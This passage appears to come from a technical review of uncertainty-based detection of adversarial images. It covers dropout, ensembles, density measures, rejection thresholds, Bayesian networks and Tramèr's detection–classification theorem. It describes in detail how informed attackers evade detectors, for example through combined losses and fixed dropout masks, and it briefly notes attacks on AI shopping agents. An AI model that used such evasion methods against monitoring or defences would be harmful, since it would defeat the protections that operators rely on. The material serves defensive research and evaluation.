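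There are two common ways to get several models. For an ensemble, the defender trains several networks separately, each from different random starting weights. Dropout sampling needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, and normally all the units stay on once training ends. In dropout sampling, the system keeps switching units off at random after training and runs the same input T times, each time through a slightly different network. The studies below used 10 to 50 runs. If only the last layers use dropout, as in one of Smith and Gal's networks, the system can compute the earlier layers once and rerun only the last ones.

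The members of an ensemble can also share most of their weights, which reduces the resources needed. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) compared such an ensemble with a full one and found almost identical results, although some come from a single run.

### Evidential outputs

Evidential networks aim to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in a single run. Instead of probabilities, the network outputs an amount of evidence e_c ≥ 0 for each class. These amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible class probabilities. In the usual version, with C classes:

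α_c = e_c + 1,  S = Σ α_c,  p_c = α_c / S,  u = C / S

Here u is the uncertainty estimate, which falls as the total evidence grows. With two classes and no evidence, the class probabilities are (0.5, 0.5) and u is 1. With evidence of 98 for each class, the probabilities are again (0.5, 0.5), but u is only about 0.01 because the training data contain many similar inputs with both labels. Training the network is difficult because it must learn to assign little evidence to inputs unlike its training data, without any examples of such inputs in that data.

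### Distance and density in feature space

A different approach checks whether the input resembles the training data, without using the model's output. Comparing raw images works badly, since shifting a picture by one pixel changes thousands of values. Researchers therefore compare features, usually the values φ(x) in the network's last hidden layer.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far φ(x) lies from the average features μ_c of the nearest class, scaled by how much the features normally vary:

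min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the features within a class. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A shift of 0.5 in the first adds 0.25 to this quantity, while the same shift in the second adds 25.

Kernel density estimation compares the input with individual training examples instead. It averages a similarity score over the n training examples of the predicted class:

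K(x) = (1/n) Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

A low value means that few training examples are close by. The defender has to choose σ carefully, because a very small σ leaves gaps between training examples and a very large one hides the difference between dense and sparse regions. Nearest-neighbour methods instead use the distance to the closest training examples.

The table compares the costs.

| Estimate | Work per prediction | Storage beyond one model |
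|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, entropy | One run | None |
| Dropout sampling | Up to T runs | None |
| Ensemble | M runs | M − 1 further models |
| Evidential output | One run | None |
| Mahalanobis distance | One run and a distance to each class | Class averages and one matrix |
| Kernel density, nearest neighbours | One run and a comparison with many training examples | Features of the training set |

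For CIFAR-10 and a network with 512 features, the Mahalanobis distance requires storing about 270,000 numbers, whereas storing the features of all 50,000 training images takes 25.6 million. An ensemble of five networks takes five times the computation for every prediction, which may be fine for a hospital scan but not for a camera in a car.

### Why adversarial examples should raise epistemic uncertainty

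Natural images are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixel values, and training data constrain a model only on and near them. Further away, models that fit the training data equally well can give very different predictions. An attacker's change does not turn one natural image into another, so it probably moves the image away from the natural ones. If so, the predictions of an ensemble's members should differ, and the mutual information should rise.

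Gal and Smith (2018) gave this argument some theoretical support by proving that idealised models can have no adversarial examples under two conditions, and that idealised Bayesian neural networks meet both. A Bayesian network averages over all settings of the weights, giving more influence to those that explain the training data well. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a large network, so Gal and Smith approximated it as closely as they could on artificial digits, where they knew each image's probability. The epistemic uncertainty tracked that probability well, and the adversarial images lay away from the data.

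Practical estimates are much cruder. Smith and Gal mapped a dropout network's uncertainty over a two-dimensional space of generated digits and found holes where the network confidently labelled meaningless shapes. An attacker can look for these holes. Combining several dropout networks closed some of them, but ensembles may have a similar problem because networks trained on the same data often make the same mistakes. That is why an attack built on a copy of a model can work on the original.

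The argument also depends on where the altered image ends up. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes three cases. If the image is far from the training data of the class it now appears to belong to, a density estimate should flag it. If it is close to those data but also close to the decision boundary, dropout uncertainty should flag it. If it is in a small pocket close to the wrong class's data and far from the boundary, both estimates may miss it.

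Smith and Gal point out a more basic limit. Mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, because the average entropy subtracted in its formula cannot be negative. If an attack pushes the average output to (0.99, 0.01), predictive entropy is 0.056, and mutual information can be no higher, however strange the image is. Ordinary attacks tend to have this effect even when they don't target the uncertainty estimate, because making the wrong class more probable usually makes the output more certain.

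### The first tests with dropout

Most of these tests measure detection by the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example gets a higher uncertainty estimate than a randomly chosen ordinary input. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

*Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017) used ten dropout runs per image and found higher uncertainty on adversarial images, but presented this as a demonstration rather than a defence. Feinman and colleagues ran a larger test, training networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They attacked only images that the networks had classified correctly. For each image they computed the variance over 50 dropout runs and the kernel density, then combined the two with logistic regression. The ordinary inputs included images with random noise, so a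 detector could not succeed by simply flagging every altered image.

The combined detector had an AUROC of 0.926 on MNIST, 0.902 on SVHN and 0.855 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 results for each attack show why it needed both estimates:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Images with higher uncertainty than the original | Images with lower density than the original | AUROC, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 74.7% | 70.1% | 0.722 |
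| Many steps, stopping once the label changes | 83.4% | 76.4% | 0.811 |
| Many steps, continuing after the label changes | 4.0% | 98.8% | 0.954 |
| Saliency map (changes selected pixels) | 93.5% | 91.5% | 0.915 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 92.9% | 92.4% | 0.922 |

When the attack continued after the label had changed, dropout uncertainty rose on only 4.0% of the images. This fits Smith and Gal's limit, because the extra steps made the network certain of the wrong answer. The density estimate still worked, since the image kept moving away from the training data.

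These results probably overstate how well the detector works. It learned to weigh the two estimates from examples of the same attacks it was tested on. Most of the attacks also made large changes, with average Euclidean distances on CIFAR-10 between 2.1 and 3.5, several times the usual limit of 0.5. Only the attack that stopped early stayed near that limit, at 0.48. None of the attacks tried to evade the detector, and Carlini and Wagner later showed that an attacker who knew about the detector could evade it.

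Smith and Gal then tested larger photographs of cats and dogs, with 20 dropout runs per image. Against a multi-step attack at the smaller of their two budgets, mutual information detected attacked images with an AUROC of 0.728. Predictive entropy from the same runs scored 0.071, far worse than guessing, because the network was more certain about the attacked images than about the ordinary ones. Reversing the entropy score to reject the most certain predictions would give 0.929, but it would also reject the easiest ordinary images, and an attacker could get past it by stopping earlier. Against a one-step attack, even mutual information reached only 0.557.

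Mutual information was the better of the two estimates, though not a strong one. Its score of 0.728 means that more than a quarter of random pairs are in the wrong order. Dropout did not make the network harder to fool in this test either. The multi-step attack changed the label on 90.0% of images with dropout on and 75.7% with it off.

*Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tuna, Catak and Eskil, 2021) found that dropout uncertainty followed the strength of an attack only around the point where the prediction starts to change. Where the attack had little effect on the prediction, a measure of closeness to the predicted class worked better. Combining all the measures gave AUROC values of up to 0.99 against standard attacks.

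Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Selective and Features based Adversarial Example Detection*, trained part of a detector to decide which inputs to accept, with a penalty if it accepted too few. They used no adversarial examples in training. With a threshold that rejected 10% of clean images, the detector caught at least 89.8% of the images from every attack they tried except PGD, for which they report an average of at least 65%. The exception matters because PGD is the usual attack for adversarial training.

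### Detection results from 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors use more than the classifier's output, but most tests still use attacks aimed only at the classifier. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) looks for unusual patterns in how a prediction depends on the model's workings. On an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, the detector's AUROC against four standard attacks on the classifier was 0.982 for PGD, 0.972 for AutoAttack, 0.888 for Square Attack and 0.880 for a one-step attack. These results are above the 0.855 that Feinman and colleagues reported for the same dataset, though the attacks and the ordinary images were different.

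*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) makes random changes to each image, such as flips, blurring and compression, and measures how much the prediction and the internal features change. An evidential classifier turns five such measurements into a decision. The AUROC was 0.921 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, in a test that included patches and geometric distortions as well as PGD. The attacker had full access to the classifier, but the paper lists attacks adapted to the detector as a remaining risk. The detector also learned from labelled examples of the same five attack types that appeared in the test, so the result is little evidence of how well it detects other types.

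Rojas (2025), in *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, trained ten small "student" networks to reproduce the features of a larger network on clean images only. The uncertainty estimate is high when the students reproduce an image's features badly or disagree with each other. Against one-step attacks on handwritten digits and house numbers, it crossed the rejection threshold before the classifier lost much accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it crossed the threshold only at perturbation sizes of roughly 8/255 to 16/255, after accuracy had dropped. The much simpler Mahalanobis distance did better against PGD on those two datasets, although that version's layer weights were learned from attacked images. Rojas also tested a fully informed attacker, who evaded every detector on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

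A defender can also examine many inputs together. *USAD* (2026) tests whether a batch of inputs differs statistically from clean data. With batches of 50 and a perturbation budget of only 1/255 on CIFAR-10, one version of its test detected 79% of batches from a one-step attack, 65% from PGD and 26% from AutoAttack. Larger batches improve detection as long as the attack changes the measured uncertainty at all. But the test does not identify which input in a batch to reject, and an attacker who needs only one malicious file accepted does not have to send 50.

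Most of these studies measure how well a detector separates altered inputs from unaltered ones, rather than how well it separates wrong predictions from right ones. If the model classifies an attacked image correctly, flagging the image counts as a success for the detector but is an unnecessary rejection for the system. The two measures differ more when the model is robust, because it classifies most attacked images correctly.

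### Setting the threshold

A threshold can follow directly from costs. In 1970 Chow described the optimal rule: reject when the expected cost of answering is higher than the cost of rejecting. If every error costs c_e and every rejection c_r, and p is the probability that the prediction is right, the rule is

reject if (1 − p) × c_e > c_r

If an error costs £200 and a human review costs £10, the system should reject any prediction with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. Some errors cost more than others. If a scan has a 3% chance of showing a tumour, and missing a tumour costs as much as 1,000 reviews, then the answer "healthy" has an expected cost of 30 reviews, so the system should reject it even though it is 97% likely to be right.

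The costs of errors and rejections are often hard to state, especially when errors harm patients and rejections take up staff time. A defender can instead set a limit on selective risk, the error rate among accepted predictions, and accept as many inputs as possible within it. Or the defender can fix coverage, the share of inputs that get a prediction, and minimise selective risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that these two approaches and the cost-based one lead to the same kind of rule. The rule accepts inputs whose expected error cost is below a threshold, rejects those above it, and sometimes has to decide at random when an input is exactly at the threshold.

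An uncertainty estimate therefore only needs to rank inputs correctly, and the defender can choose the threshold afterwards. Chow's rule in its direct form also requires p to be a true probability, which it usually isn't under attack. For example, many of the digits that Goodfellow and colleagues' network misread would pass a 95% threshold.

A threshold based on clean data avoids the need for true probabilities. To keep 99% of correct clean predictions, the defender does the following:

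1. Collect clean inputs that were not used in training, and keep those that the model classifies correctly.
2. Compute the uncertainty estimate for each and sort the values.
3. Set the threshold so that 1% of the values lie above it.

With 1,000 such inputs, the threshold depends on the ten highest values. The true share of correct predictions it rejects could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%, so a larger sample is worth having.

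This method controls how many clean inputs are rejected, but not how many attacks get through. Even a low false-alarm rate can create a lot of work. At a rate of 1%, a service that handles 100,000 clean images a day would send about 1,000 of them to reviewers, and at the 10% used by Aldahdooh and colleagues it would send about 10,000. If ten attacks arrive on the same day and the rule flags nine, fewer than one in 100 flagged images is an attack at the 1% rate, and fewer than one in 1,000 at the 10% rate, so reviewers may stop looking for attacks.

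Other methods set the threshold from a target selective risk. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) does this for software that identifies molecules from laboratory measurements. The user states a target risk and a confidence level, and an algorithm chooses a threshold that should keep the risk below the target with that confidence. This guarantee depends on future inputs resembling those used to set the threshold. The usual guarantee of conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers instead of one, depends on the same assumption, which an attacker deliberately breaks.

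### Scoring a rejection rule on ten predictions

Suppose a model makes ten predictions, seven right and three wrong. The table ranks them from least to most uncertain. Each row shows what happens if the system accepts that prediction and all those above it.

| Rank | Prediction | Coverage | Selective risk | Accepted and wrong, as a share of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 10% | 0% | 0% |
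| 2 | Right | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Wrong | 30% | 33.3% | 10% |
| 4 | Right | 40% | 25.0% | 10% |
| 5 | Right | 50% | 20.0% | 10% |
| 6 | Right | 60% | 16.7% | 10% |
| 7 | Right | 70% | 14.3% | 10% |
| 8 | Wrong | 80% | 25.0% | 20% |
| 9 | Wrong | 90% | 33.3% | 30% |
| 10 | Right | 100% | 30.0% | 30% |

At 70% coverage the system makes one error in seven accepted predictions, compared with three in ten without rejection. The confident error at rank 3 is the kind that attackers want, and lowering the threshold enough to reject it would reduce coverage to 20%.

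The AUROC for errors compares uncertainty estimates without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty estimate than a randomly chosen right one. For example, three wrong and seven right predictions form 21 pairs. If the wrong prediction has the higher estimate in 14 of them, the AUROC is 14/21, or about 0.67.

AUROC ignores how many errors the model makes. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, therefore introduced AUGRC, which averages the last column of the table over all coverage levels. More exactly, it is the area under a line that starts at zero and passes through the ten values. Here it is 0.115. A formula gives the same result from the AUROC and the accuracy a:

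AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

With a = 0.7, this is 0.070 + 0.045 = 0.115. A perfect ranking of the same ten predictions would score 0.045, and a random ranking would average 0.150.

An older measure averages the selective risk instead, so it depends heavily on the few most confident predictions. With ten predictions, an error at rank 1 adds 0.293 to the average and one at rank 2 adds 0.193. For AUGRC, they add 0.095 and 0.085. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that the older measure gave a better score to a method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking, because of a few confident errors on images that were ambiguous or had the wrong label. Changing the measure changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six datasets.

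AUGRC suits a comparison of the two defences because both can improve it. Suppose an undefended model classifies 5% of attacked images correctly and has a perfect uncertainty estimate. Its AUGRC is 0.451. An adversarially trained model that classifies 75% correctly, with an estimate no better than random, has an AUGRC of 0.125, which is better because lower values are better. The perfect estimate is still useful, since it would allow the undefended system to accept only the 5% of images it classifies correctly. AUGRC also counts higher coverage levels, which nobody would choose for that system, so a defender should also report the selective risk and coverage at the planned threshold.

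### Natural shifts and unfamiliar inputs

Even without an attacker, a model trained only on cats and lorries cannot label a horse correctly. Adversarial training won't change that, so the model should reject the input. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) compared uncertainty estimates on inputs from outside the training data, some similar to it and others clearly different. The highest class probability, which the model already outputs, had an AUROC of 0.859 on the similar inputs and 0.909 on the others. A nearest-neighbour method did better, with 0.887 and 0.934. Ensembles that duplicate only the last layer, scored by mutual information, ranged from 0.812 to 0.858 on the similar inputs and from 0.858 to 0.912 on the others, so none clearly beat the highest class probability.

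Traub and colleagues found similar results on natural corruptions. On CIFAR-10, the AUGRC of the highest class probability was 0.005 on ordinary test images and 0.068 on corrupted ones. Averaging over dropout runs reduced the latter to 0.060, while mutual information from dropout gave 0.065. No method beat the highest class probability in every test. Mutual information was clearly better than entropy against most of Smith and Gal's attacks, and *Singular Value Ensembles* also found it more informative for images of unfamiliar classes. The best estimate thus seems to depend on the kind of failure. Manchingal (2025) notes in *Epistemic Deep Learning* that studies also tend to use different measures for different kinds of model, which makes comparison harder.

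Simpler estimates, such as entropy, dropout sampling and ensembles, work without adversarial examples. They use only the ordinary training data, and the defender can set the rejection threshold on clean inputs. Detectors that learn from adversarial examples, such as *AEGIS* and the combined detector of Feinman and colleagues, lose part of this advantage. Rejection can also reveal that an attack is under way, because a cluster of rejections gives the operator a reason to investigate. Rojas points out that a robust model may classify an attacked input correctly without anyone noticing the attempt.

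## Testing the rejection rule against an informed attacker

Most published detection rates come from attacks aimed at the classifier alone. An attacker who knows about the rejection rule needs an altered input x′ that meets three conditions at once:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,  f(x′) ≠ y,  u(x′) ≤ τ

Here x is the original input, f(x′) the predicted label, y the correct one, u the uncertainty estimate and τ the rejection threshold. An ordinary attack searches for inputs that meet the first two conditions, but its objective doesn't penalise inputs that the rule rejects. If a detector flags 99% of the results, that rate describes only the inputs this attack tends to find, and others within the budget might still be misclassified without being rejected.

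In the earlier worked example, with weights (2, −1, 0.5), the attacker moved the input (0.3, 0.5, 0.4) to (0.2, 0.6, 0.3), which lowered the score from 0.30 to −0.05 and made the prediction wrong. A detector that rejects any input whose third feature is below 0.35 would catch this attack. But an attacker who knows the rule can move the input to (0.2, 0.6, 0.35) instead, which the detector accepts. The score there is −0.025, so the prediction is still wrong.

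### Attacking the classifier and the detector together

In a deep network nobody can read the gap off the weights, so the attacker has to search for it. Carlini and Wagner do this with a combined loss. Their attack looks for the x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c × ( ℓ_class(x′) + ℓ_detect(x′) )

The term ℓ_class is positive until the classifier outputs the class the attacker wants. The term ℓ_detect, for example max(u(x′) − τ, 0), is positive until the detector accepts the input. The constant c weights these two terms against the size of the change, and the attacker finds a suitable value by trying several values.

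If the detector is a neural network, the attacker can instead treat "adversarial" as one more class. Suppose the detector outputs a number d that is positive when it flags an input, and the classifier's highest class score is 8. The attacker gives the extra class a score of (d + 1) × 8. If d = 0.5, this score is 12 and the input is labelled "adversarial". If d = −0.5, it is 4 and the classifier's original label is kept. Any standard attack that makes this enlarged classifier output a wrong label other than "adversarial" therefore fools the original classifier and evades the detector.

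A poor choice of loss can make the attack fail. If one term varies over several orders of magnitude while the others hardly change, no value of c balances them and the search gets stuck. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious loss often made a defence look much stronger than it was.

### Ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. Against an attacker who knew both the classifier and the detector, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. Even against a strong attack that was not designed to evade the detector, six of the ten did much worse than their designers believed they would.

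The table shows some of the results. Carlini and Wagner measured how far, in Euclidean distance, the attacker had to move an image to get the wrong label accepted, instead of fixing a budget. A good detector should make that distance much larger.

| Detector | Dataset | Result against an unaware attacker | Average distance, no detector | Average distance, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
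| Extra "adversarial" class | MNIST | 98.5% detected | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network that inspects the image | MNIST | 98% detected | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network that inspects inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% detected, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | Effective, no rate given | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST | 75% detected | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | 95% detected | About 0.2 | 1.1 |

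The extra-class detector caught 98.5% of attacks by attackers unaware of it, but the informed attacker evaded it every time with images only 10% further from the originals. Hiding the detector's parameters hardly helped. Carlini and Wagner trained one copy on half the data and used it to attack a second copy, trained on the other half, without looking at the second copy's parameters. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, at an average distance of 5.3 from the originals, compared with 5.1 for a network with no detector.

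Some detectors had learned a quirk of the dataset. One relied on altered digits differing from natural ones in their least important components, the directions in which the training images hardly vary. On MNIST, those directions correspond mostly to border pixels, which are nearly always black in a natural digit and slightly grey after an attack. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving those pixels black. The difference did not exist on CIFAR-10, where images fill the whole frame.

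Kernel density did well on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10, even against an attacker unaware of the defence. In 80% of the CIFAR-10 cases, the altered image had a higher density than the original, so a rule that rejects low densities would be more likely to reject the original. Feinman and colleagues, who proposed the method, had found that the same kind of attack lowered the density of 92.4% of images. The two teams may have used different networks and attack settings, but a measure that attacks can either raise or lower is a poor basis for a defence.

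### Dropout uncertainty, the strongest of the ten

Of the defences Carlini and Wagner tested, dropout uncertainty was the hardest to defeat. They allowed the detector 30 runs per image. Their first attack added "adversarial" as an extra class, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They would have reported a fairly good defence if they had stopped there, but they continued testing.

The fault lay in their attack, because the classifier's raw scores and the variance of its probabilities behave very differently as the image changes, and no constant c could balance them. They then dropped the detector from the loss. The new attack fixed several random choices of which units to switch off, and each choice gave an ordinary network. It then searched for one image that all of these networks assigned to the same wrong class. If enough networks agree, the variance is low and the detector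 accepts the image. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time.

The attack needed larger changes than before. On CIFAR-10 the average distance rose about fivefold, though the changes remained invisible to a person. On MNIST they were close to noticeable. Carlini and Wagner call dropout the only defence of the ten that they did not completely break, which does not quite match their own count of two detectors that help only on simple data. They explain that an image that fools many random versions of a network has to be about as strong as one that transfers to a network the attacker has never seen. Dropout therefore removes much of the advantage of full access, but the attack still works.

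Later defences have fared no better. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), researchers got around seven of nine defences accepted at one 2018 conference, and then broke all thirteen in a set published between 2018 and 2020. The seven had obfuscated gradients, which gave attackers no useful direction even though adversarial examples still existed. Defences that clean the input instead of rejecting it are also weaker against an informed attacker. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested AI agents on altered web-shop pages. With JPEG compression as the defence, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about it and 8.3% against one who did. With added random noise, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, but the drops are far too large to be chance.

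### The dispute over Bayesian networks

Dropout only roughly approximates a Bayesian network's average over all weight settings. One might hope that better approximations would detect what dropout misses. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, tested this with four methods:

- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws weight settings by simulating a moving particle. With enough draws it approaches the exact Bayesian average, but it is so slow that they used it only on a network with about 100,000 parameters.
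- Dropout sampling is the method that Carlini and Wagner had already attacked.
- Parameter-space variational inference (PSVI) learns a mean and a spread for every weight.
- Function-space variational inference (FSVI) does something similar for the network's outputs, and was the best of the fast methods at the time.

The attacks used budgets of 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. At every step, each attack averaged the predictions of ten sampled networks and followed the gradient of the loss computed from that average. Plain PGD took 40 steps and aimed only to reduce accuracy. PGD+ added 40 steps that lowered the model's uncertainty about the image while staying within the original budget.

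To test detection, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones first, and averaged the accuracy of the accepted predictions over all rejection rates. Random rejection scores 50. If the classifier is always right on clean images and always wrong on attacked ones, a perfect detector scores about 85 and the worst possible one about 15. (Feng and colleagues give 87.5 and 12.5, which treat the curves as straight lines.)

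| Method and dataset | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, PGD | Detection score, PGD | Detection score, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, MNIST | 99.3% | 0.6% | 63.2 | 60.2 |
| Dropout, MNIST | 99.4% | 0.5% | 24.6 | 27.3 |
| HMC, FashionMNIST | 92.3% | 6.7% | 47.7 | 41.3 |
| Dropout, FashionMNIST | 93.0% | 5.4% | 31.9 | 28.9 |
| Dropout, CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 4.2% | 22.9 | 19.7 |
| PSVI, CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 5.3% | 19.8 | 19.9 |
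| FSVI, CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 5.2% | 20.8 | 20.1 |

The Bayesian averages were no harder to fool than an ordinary single network, which kept 4.7% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10. Detection on that dataset was also far worse than random, even under the attack that did not take uncertainty into account. As Feinman and colleagues had seen with dropout, an attack that continues after the label has changed makes the networks agree strongly on the wrong answer. Here they agreed more strongly on it than they did on the right answer for many clean images, so the rule rejects those clean images before the attacked ones. A one-step attack did not have this effect, and detection scores on CIFAR-10 were between 77 and 85.

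Feng and colleagues conclude that detection fails for every method. That seems slightly too strong for HMC, which stayed above the random score on MNIST even under PGD+. A small benefit would not be surprising, because HMC is the closest of the four methods to the idealised network for which Gal and Smith proved that adversarial examples cannot exist. But the benefit disappeared on FashionMNIST, and running HMC at the size of a modern image classifier requires a supercomputer. The detection tests also used total uncertainty rather than the epistemic part.

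Several papers had reported that Bayesian networks resist attacks or detect them. Feng and colleagues checked the papers' public code and found mistakes that weakened the attacks or made the detector look better than it was.

The code for Smith and Gal's test on photographs of cats and dogs contained three errors. It left the network's normalisation layers in training mode, where an output depends on the other images in the same batch. Clean, noisy and attacked images went through in separate batches, so the detector could distinguish them by batch effects. The code also clipped the pixel values of the noisy comparison images to between 0 and 1, although the scale ran to 255. This made those images nearly identical and gave them very low uncertainty. Finally, the attack applied the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, to outputs that were already probabilities. With ten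 classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.23, so the attack uses badly distorted values for the network's confidence.

After the corrections, rejecting the most uncertain images no longer raised accuracy, and epistemic uncertainty did no better than total uncertainty. Feng and colleagues used a different measure from Smith and Gal, so there is no corrected value for the original AUROC of 0.728, but that figure can no longer count as evidence that mutual information detects attacks.

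*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) gives the best opposing argument, a theoretical case that Bayesian networks resist gradient-based attacks. Natural images form a thin surface in the space of all possible images, and training does not determine how a network's output changes as an input moves off that surface. For each network whose output slopes one way, another fits the data equally well and slopes the opposite way. Bayesian averaging cancels these slopes, leaving no gradient for an attack to follow.

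They prove this for infinitely wide networks, an exact Bayesian average and data on a flat surface, and they note that it protects only against gradient-based attacks. The slopes cancel on the surface, but PGD normally starts from a random point just off it. Even if the slope is zero at the original image, the model may still give a wrong answer for a slightly different image.

In experiments by Bortolussi and colleagues, an HMC network resisted PGD on 86.4% of MNIST images and an ordinary network on 33.4%. On FashionMNIST the figures were 63.9% and 41.0%. The budgets were 0.1 and 0.05, smaller than those of Feng and colleagues, and PGD took 15 steps. The attack also averaged the gradients of the sampled networks, which lets opposite slopes cancel. Feng and colleagues argue that it should use the gradient of the averaged prediction instead. Bortolussi and colleagues also found an advantage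 against an attack that uses no gradients, but resisting this weaker attack does not make a defence secure if PGD can break it.

When Feng and colleagues re-examined this line of work, they found the second softmax again, along with class scores so large that many gradients rounded to zero. Their corrections lowered the reported accuracy under PGD from 97.0% to 2.2% for HMC on MNIST, and from 93.8% to 0.07% for variational inference. They also tested their own networks at smaller budgets and found no significant difference between Bayesian and ordinary ones, so budget size does not explain the disagreement. They dispute only that the theorem describes networks of realistic size, not the theorem itself.

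A third method, from Jiaru Zhang and others in 2021, added a training penalty intended to make Bayesian networks more robust. The original test attacked one randomly chosen network instead of the average, and used steps of at least 10,000 on pixel values that run from 0 to 1. Correcting both errors and the second softmax lowered accuracy at an attack budget of 0.16 from 11.4% to 4.2%.

**Attacks built on another network.** *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks* (Pang, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) reports that under PGD, Bayesian networks classified 73–79% of attacked traffic signs correctly, compared with 2.4% for an ordinary network. But Pang and colleagues built all the altered images against the ordinary network and then showed the same images to the Bayesian ones. The experiment therefore measures how well an attack transfers to a different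 model. This gives a fair idea of what happens when the attacker doesn't know which model is in use, but not of what happens when the attacker does. Even with these transferred attacks, the Bayesian networks' accuracy on satellite images was only 21–28%.

The studies that favour Bayesian networks used transferred images, averaged gradients or faulty code. The one team that attacked the averaged prediction directly found hardly any robustness.

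### Why a robust detector implies a robust classifier

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proves that detecting an attack is not much easier than classifying the attacked image correctly. A detector is robust on an input x at distance ε if it accepts x with the right label and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the right label or rejects. He shows that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust on the same inputs at distance ε/2.

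The classifier works as follows on an input x̂ that someone may have altered:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts, output its label.
2. If it rejects, search all the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that one.
3. If there is none, guess.

To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust at ε on an input x, and the attacker moves x by at most ε/2, to x̂.

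- Suppose the detector accepts x̂. Since x̂ is within ε of x, a robust detector can only have accepted it with the right label.
- Suppose the detector rejects x̂. The search in step 2 cannot come back empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x.
- The search may find some other accepted input x′ instead. It lies within ε/2 of x̂, which lies within ε/2 of x, so x′ is at most ε from x. Its label must therefore be right too.

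In every case the classifier outputs the correct label, which completes the proof.

A number line shows why the distance has to be halved. Suppose the original input is at 0 and ε is 8. The detector gives the right label from −3 to 3, rejects everything else up to 8 in either direction, and gives a wrong label beyond 8. The classifier searches within 4 of the input it receives. If the attacker moves the input to 4, the search runs from 0 to 8, and the only label it can find is the right one. If the attacker moves the input to 5, the search runs from 1 to 9 and might return the wrong label at 8.5.

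Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

The converse of the theorem also holds. One can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. This detector also rejects some clean images, so its accuracy on clean images falls to the classifier's robust accuracy.

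### Using the theorem as a plausibility check

Suppose a paper claims that its CIFAR-10 detector is robust on 90% of images at 8/255. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. So either the claim is wrong or the detector contains a large, unreported advance in classification.

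Many papers give only error rates at some threshold. Tramèr converts these with a simple bound:

robust accuracy with rejection ≥ 1 − (clean error + false alarms + missed attacks)

One detector from 2021 had a clean error of 5%, a false alarm rate of 20% and a miss rate of 19% on CIFAR-10, at a Euclidean budget of 4. These rates imply that a classifier could reach a robust accuracy of at least 56% at a budget of 2, where the best classifier had reached 10%. An AUROC alone cannot be converted in this way, which is a good reason to publish more than the AUROC.

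Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier better than the best known, in some cases much better. Lee and colleagues claimed at least 81% robust accuracy for their Mahalanobis detector at 20/255, when the best classifier reached 59% at 10/255. The gap was smaller for the detector of Feinman and colleagues, at 43% against 36%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks that ignored the detector. The 2021 example was tested against an adaptive attack, but the attack was evidently too weak. Its budget on MNIST was large enough to turn most digits into digits of another class, and the detector still appeared to work.

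Passing the check proves little, since a modest claim can still be wrong. The comparison also has to use current figures, because classifiers have improved since 2022 and a claim that looked impossible then may now be ambitious but possible.

### What the theorem leaves open

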